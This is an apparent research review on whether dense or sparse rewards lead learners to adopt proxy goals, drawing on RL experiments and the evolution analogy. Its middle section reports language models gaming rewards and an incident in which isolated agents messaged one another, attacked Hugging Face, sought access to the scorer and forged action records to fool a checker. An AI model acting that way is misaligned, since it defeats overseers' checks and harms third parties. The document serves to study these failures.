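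The habit would be a more serious problem if it outlasted the bonus. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides indirect evidence that it could. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained for a second stage with a different object as the goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then tested the 108 agents' preferences in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

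The preferences were surprisingly orderly. A single score for each object, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, the agent still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

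If subgoals behave like these objects, an agent that first trains with a bonus for keys may keep valuing keys after the designer removes the bonus. But Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, not how often rewards arrived. Every agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. They also found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. What an agent learns evidently depends on details of the network and the images as well as the reward.

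Dense rewards could help if learners adopt proxies because the true reward is too rare, since good intermediate feedback may make them less likely to find their own. In CoinRun, though, the obvious dense reward would be for getting closer to the coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, this would mostly reward the agent for moving right, which is the proxy it learned. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment.

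### Changing the reward's density and then the test

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment that comes close to testing which goal was learned. They built 3D mazes that both children and artificial agents can explore, and planned to test 60 children aged four to six. In the dense condition, a trail of apples leads to the goal, while the sparse condition has no apples. Each child then looks for the goal again, first without apples and then with the most direct route blocked. The design follows classic experiments with rats.

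The researchers expected the apples to help until the route was blocked. A child or an agent that had only followed the trail would know little about the rest of the maze and take longer to find another way. In the preliminary data, children who had apples did explore less, but to the researchers' surprise this didn't hurt them when the route was blocked. The paper reports no results for artificial agents, only the prediction.

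The conditions may also have differed in more than reward density. The main text describes a sparse condition with a goal but no apples, while the appendix describes children exploring a first maze with no goal. In the appendix's version, the children without apples explored freely while the others followed a trail to something.

A bad result in the blocked maze would not have indicated a wrong goal either. A child who is slow to find another route still wants to get to the same place. The experiment tests ability, specifically whether dense rewards leave a learner with a poorer map.

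The same limitation applies to an experiment in *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), which presents a method for encouraging curiosity in groups of agents. The experiment trained agents with either dense or sparse rewards and tested all of them with sparse rewards. The agents trained on dense rewards did worse with every algorithm, which is a reason to be careful about relying on dense rewards that will later disappear. But the test measured performance, so these agents may have done worse without pursuing a different goal.

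None of these experiments varies both the training budget and the density of the reward, then tests for a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the budget and tested for a wrong goal, but kept the reward the same. Kosoy and colleagues varied the density but tested exploration. CoinRun would be convenient for an experiment that does all three. Researchers could train agents for several lengths of time, with and without a reward for approaching the coin, then move the coin and count how many agents run past it.

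### Language models that pursue the score

A language model could also learn to value the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats this as one of several related possible goals that would all do well in training, including high reward for the whole attempt, strong reinforcement of each action, and being the model the developer ends up using.

Varied training, which worked in the grid worlds, would be much less effective here. An agent whose goal is cheese and an agent whose goal is a high score both go to the cheese, wherever the designer puts it. They act differently only where a high score is possible without doing the task. Training on those situations would violate an assumption of the worst-case regret guarantee, which is that the reward is right in every training situation.

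Redwood Research argues that the timing of rewards could influence which of these goals a model learns. In basic policy-gradient training, an action's reinforcement depends on its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action's return equals the total reward for the attempt. A model whose goal is a high total then behaves the same as one whose goal is a high return on its current action. With rewards at several steps, the two models can behave differently. Suppose that at step 5 a model can tamper with the score it received at step 2. Tampering would raise the total but not the return on the action at step 5, which counts only rewards from then on.

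On this argument, step rewards could favour a narrower kind of selfishness. Redwood Research thinks this may be safer, because a model could hardly seize control of anything with a single action, and its actions would have less reason to work together. It suggests using MONA to produce such models. This argument for step rewards is more specific than the usual one, that they leave a model less freedom, but no experiment supports it. The distinction between step rewards and a single final reward is also imperfect, because common training methods limit the size of each action's update, which can give actions different incentives even with one final reward.

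To test whether a model has learned to pursue reward itself, Redwood Research proposes giving it real control over its own training in an isolated environment, truthfully telling it so, and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Developers could also keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only for evaluation. If they then train against the behavior these tests reveal, they may only produce a model that passes the tests and whose goal is harder to detect.

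Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* brings the argument closer to current systems. It describes models that write the expected answers to tests into their programs, train on test data and play down problems in their work. According to the essay, this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles the pursuit of good scores. The essay calls its analysis speculative and allows for more ordinary explanations of poor work, such as a model never having had useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check.

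A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues describes models that learned to game their training rewards and then misbehaved in other settings too. Brown and Young cite it among several cases of unexpected and often concerning behaviour after further training. It involves both reward gaming and misgeneralization, because training on a flawed reward led to behaviour that the reward never reinforced. The study is evidence about what happens after a model learns to cheat, and much weaker evidence about whether a denser reward would have prevented the cheating.

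The most detailed evidence about the goals of a group of current models comes from a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analysed the agents' messages and reasoning.

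By then, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings. They held back because they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for information about the scorer. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The classifiers marked 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. METR judged overall that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding answers.

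The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the string. In response, they tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and they developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the agents' records that METR examined contained such fakes, all of them apparently small tests. This is relevant to process rewards because an agent that wants to pass a check on its steps may forge the evidence the checker sees. Such a check constrains behaviour only if the agent cannot tamper with that evidence.

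The investigation can't show that rewarding only final results produces agents like these, because it didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or include a comparison with a model trained on step rewards. The impossible tasks left many agents with no honest way to pass, and the message board let them recruit one another.

Some of the agents' behavior also fits poorly with a simple desire for a high score. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to get information for the others. Some had little to lose because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway, but the classifiers also marked 21 of the 100 as wanting to help their peers. To find out whether the reward caused this behavior, a developer would have to train the same model on the same tasks, once with outcome rewards and once with step rewards, then give both versions an impossible task and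 a way to reach the scorer.

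## Natural selection as a test case

No experiment has settled whether dense rewards lead to wrong goals, so people often look for evidence in human evolution, in which a slow search over genomes produced animals that learn quickly from rewards.

### The argument in steps

Biologists measure reproductive success by inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an animal's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives to have, weighted by how closely related they are. The argument runs as follows:

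1. Genes that raise fitness become more common, so fitness acts like an outcome reward.
2. This signal is sparse and late. Someone who eats twice a day has had about 14,600 meals by the age of 20, but perhaps no children. An animal can't learn anything from its own death.
3. An animal has one lifetime in which to learn. Selection therefore favoured brains with built-in rewards for things that usually led to reproduction, such as food, sex and company.
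4. Animals learn to pursue those things, not fitness itself.
5. When their surroundings change, the built-in rewards stay the same but may no longer lead to reproduction. People who use contraception enjoy sex without having children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* takes this as a warning that training an AI on an exact, simple score does not necessarily produce an AI that pursues that score.

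### Two readings of the same facts

On a pessimistic reading, this is goal misgeneralization caused by a limited learner's need for frequent signals. The built-in rewards correlated with fitness for most of human history, as keys did with opened chests in the keys experiment. A designer who uses dense rewards because the real goal is reached too rarely should then expect the system to learn the dense rewards as its goals.

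The optimistic reading relies on the same steps. It is hard to make any animal want fitness, but easy to make it want food, affection or revenge, because feedback on these comes repeatedly within a lifetime. Nearly everyone, even in very different societies, ends up wanting them. Well-chosen dense rewards might therefore instil goals reliably.

The readings differ in what they compare to the designer's goal. The pessimistic reading fits better if the goal is like fitness, which comes too rarely and too late to reward directly, and the optimistic reading fits better if the designer can recognize the goal and reward it immediately. A commenter in the discussion *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* objects to the optimistic reading because nobody set human values as a target in advance. A similar process could produce values again, but we shouldn't expect them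 to match human values.

Another comment there separates two steps, from selection to the human reward system and from that reward system to human values. Contraception illustrates a different kind of failure depending on the step. If the trained system is the genome, modern life is a new situation and the case resembles goal misgeneralization. If the trained system is a person learning within one lifetime, the case is closer to reward gaming, because the person is pursuing the rewards they actually receive, which are an imperfect stand-in for fitness.

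*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success measured in descendants, and that there is no trace of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing. With about eight billion people alive, the success is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what goals humans have. The CoinRun agent also reached the coin reliably in training, yet when researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

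### Was fitness ever the target?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (Sotala, 2023) disputes the first step. When soot darkened English cities, birds ate the light-coloured moths and dark ones became common. Cleaner air later reversed the change. On this view, selection acted on colour, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured one colour over another. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* supports this use of the word, comparing four definitions of fitness and arguing that under each of them, fitness can measure the intensity of selection.

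If natural selection never had a single target, then people haven't strayed from one. Sotala expects AI systems to stay closer to their training goal than people have stayed to fitness, because a developer can keep that goal constant throughout training.

One commenter replies that it is still fair to describe selection as having a constant target. A species that moves between climates has faced selection for "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" all along. Few animals have the whole rule because complicated rules are hard to build and maintain. Whichever description is better, an animal could not have learned directly from its number of descendants. The objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that people abandoned a goal than the claim that they needed frequent rewards.

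Sotala also doubts the contraception example. Even without modern contraception, some foraging societies limited family size through infanticide, while farmers, who could use children's labour, had more children. In a 2022 study, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. People may be weighing the same desires as before under new conditions.

He accepts the weaker version of the argument, that a behaviour can persist after its consequences have changed, but rejects the stronger version, that human behaviour has become unrecognizable by the standards of its original goal. Another commenter objects that abstract drives can produce entirely new actions even when the drives themselves stay the same. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are old, but only recently did they lead people to eradicate smallpox.

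### Selecting genomes and training a model

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that selection and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.) Selection changes genomes, which set up a brain and its rewards, while AI training directly changes the parameters that produce behaviour. What a brain learns is lost when it dies, except for what culture passes on. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once.

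Pope also argues that each person learns afresh in the environment they grow up in. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two systems trained on different data than one system that moves from training to a test.

This is a strong objection to treating contraception as evidence of how badly AI systems will misgeneralize. It does not affect the second and third steps, because a brain that makes a billion updates between adjustments to its genome needs some other source of feedback. The worry about AI also does not depend on the analogy, since the CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal through ordinary training.

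*One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* adds that selection typically needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in mammals, at least 10,000 times longer than developers need to change a model. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue that presents both sides, one character expects the first very capable AI's goals to bear no resemblance to its training score. The other answers that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. That is true, but a network that had learned a proxy could succeed at the same tasks.

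Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a hypothetical AI that learns the way he thinks brains do. A fixed reward function scores its experience, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting its desires to predict that score. He attributes goal misgeneralization to desires not updating, and reward gaming to updates that make things worse. With too much updating, desires come to fit even the flaws in the reward function.

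If human desires work this way, more learning within a lifetime brings them closer to the built-in rewards rather than to fitness. People who avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction are deliberately preventing one such change in their desires.

Byrnes hypothesizes that human compassion depends on selective updating. In his account, the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when they are physically present, then applies what it has learned to absent people without revising it. This would explain why people don't lose their compassion each time they could harm a stranger without consequences. One reader objects that for most of history, people showed little compassion even for slaves they saw every day, and gives culture a larger role.

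### Why people do not want grandchildren above all

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but they could have pursued it indirectly by trying to have more surviving grandchildren. They could count grandchildren, and the number who survive tracks fitness much better than sex or sweet food does. People who wanted grandchildren above all would probably have left more descendants. Yet for most people, any such wish competes with comfort, status, curiosity and much else.

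One explanation is people's limited ability to reason. Planning for grandchildren requires working out how today's friendships or quarrels will affect a family decades later. A commenter on Sotala's essay argues that for most of human evolution, people who reasoned explicitly about fitness would have made too many mistakes, so it was better to "hardcode some right answers".

Factors other than a shortage of thinking time could also explain why people have no overriding wish for grandchildren. People may not have been intelligent enough for such long plans, however much time they had. Selection also had to modify existing brains, which already had rewards for food and sex. And genes influence goals only indirectly, through brain development, so perhaps no small mutation could strengthen this one desire. The absence of this wish is therefore weak evidence that limited computation forces a learner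 to rely on proxies.

A built-in reward for having grandchildren would come too late to teach a child anything. If people have children at 20, they would first receive this reward at about 40. Until then, it could influence their behaviour only through planning, which requires thought.

### Simulations in which rewards evolve

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can let reward functions evolve in small artificial worlds. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did this without a fitness function. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each agent learns by reinforcement learning from its own reward,

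r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used to move).

A child inherits its parent's two weights, w_food and w_act, with small random changes. It doesn't inherit the parent's policy, so every newborn starts with a random network.

The weights started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs. The weight for movement became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three, which saves energy by discouraging movement. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns because it gives them feedback before they have eaten anything. If so, selection sometimes produced a dense reward for exploration, similar to the one that helped Sorg's bird find worms.

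They then varied the size of the world and the location of the food:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Rewards that evolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6,310 | 1.0 | Food positive; movement slightly negative or strongly positive |
| Larger | 5,718 | 0.8 | Similar, with slightly lower rewards for movement |
| Smaller | 120,668 | 4.5 | Food weakly positive; no pattern for movement |
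| Food in the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no change |
| Food that changes location | 6,794 | 0.96 | Food positive; movement mostly negative |

Strong rewards evolved only where food was hard to find. This fits the idea that useful built-in rewards matter most to a learner with little time and feedback. But the researchers offer a simpler explanation, that selection was weak in the easy worlds because almost any agent could survive. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because lifetimes and food supply changed together.

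Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, along with rewards for seeing a predator or another prey animal. Built-in fear warns prey before they are killed. Fear often evolved, and it was stronger when predators could catch prey more easily. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators. These prey also had a strong reward for being near other prey, so grouping may have protected them instead.

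When less food was available, more prey evolved to avoid each other. In a separate world, stationary pits replaced the predators, and agents lost ten units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provided, each time they hit one. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits despite the danger, probably because uneaten food collected around them.

In both simulations, the researchers chose what the agents could find rewarding, and selection only set the weights. The results show that selection can produce useful proxies without anyone scoring fitness, but they don't show that it favors dense rewards over sparse ones. The researchers also didn't test for goal misgeneralization, which would require moving evolved agents into a changed world.

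Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies in relatives, instead of letting proxy rewards evolve. In two simple worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. They describe the reward as "given by God", so the method works only in a simulation.

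*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewards of this kind. One adds 1 for every birth and subtracts 1 for every death, weighted by how genetically similar the individual is to the agent. A program can calculate this reward at every step, although no animal can sense it. A learner may therefore be able to pursue something like fitness if an outside observer tracks births and deaths and reports the result often enough.

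In *Habitats*, Google DeepMind researchers Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) use a similar process as an engineering tool. They have language models write and modify reward programs, and train a new policy on each one with a fixed budget. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores higher on that reward than a random policy and every other policy in the population. This selects for rewards that an agent can learn from within the budget, much as the optimistic reading supposes natural selection did. But the process has no outer goal like fitness, so it can't show whether rewards that are easy to learn from stay faithful to such a goal.

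### A vast budget and short lives

Natural selection optimized animals using an enormous amount of computation. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations over evolutionary history, or roughly 10^25 operations a second for 10^16 seconds. She estimated that one human brain performs about 10^24 operations from birth to adulthood. Both figures are very rough, but the first is about 10^17 times the second.

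Agents still needed frequent rewards despite that budget, because no single learner could use it. In the standard world of the 2024 simulation, an agent lived for about 6,300 steps on average and updated its policy once every 1,024 steps. An average lifetime therefore allowed about six updates and six pieces of food, and running the simulation for more generations would not give an agent more of either.

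Selection could in principle have built in the right behaviour instead of rewards, as it did for many instincts. But the human genome holds at most about six billion bits, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection separately. They can more easily specify a few rewards and leave the rest to learning. The outer budget then goes into finding good rewards, as it did in the boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues.

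Culture partly removes this barrier for people. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Culture may also lead some people to care about the distant future, which no built-in reward could give them feedback on.

AI training mostly lacks this barrier. A developer can use most of the budget to train a single network, which keeps its parameters from one update to the next, so a larger budget can give that network more experience.
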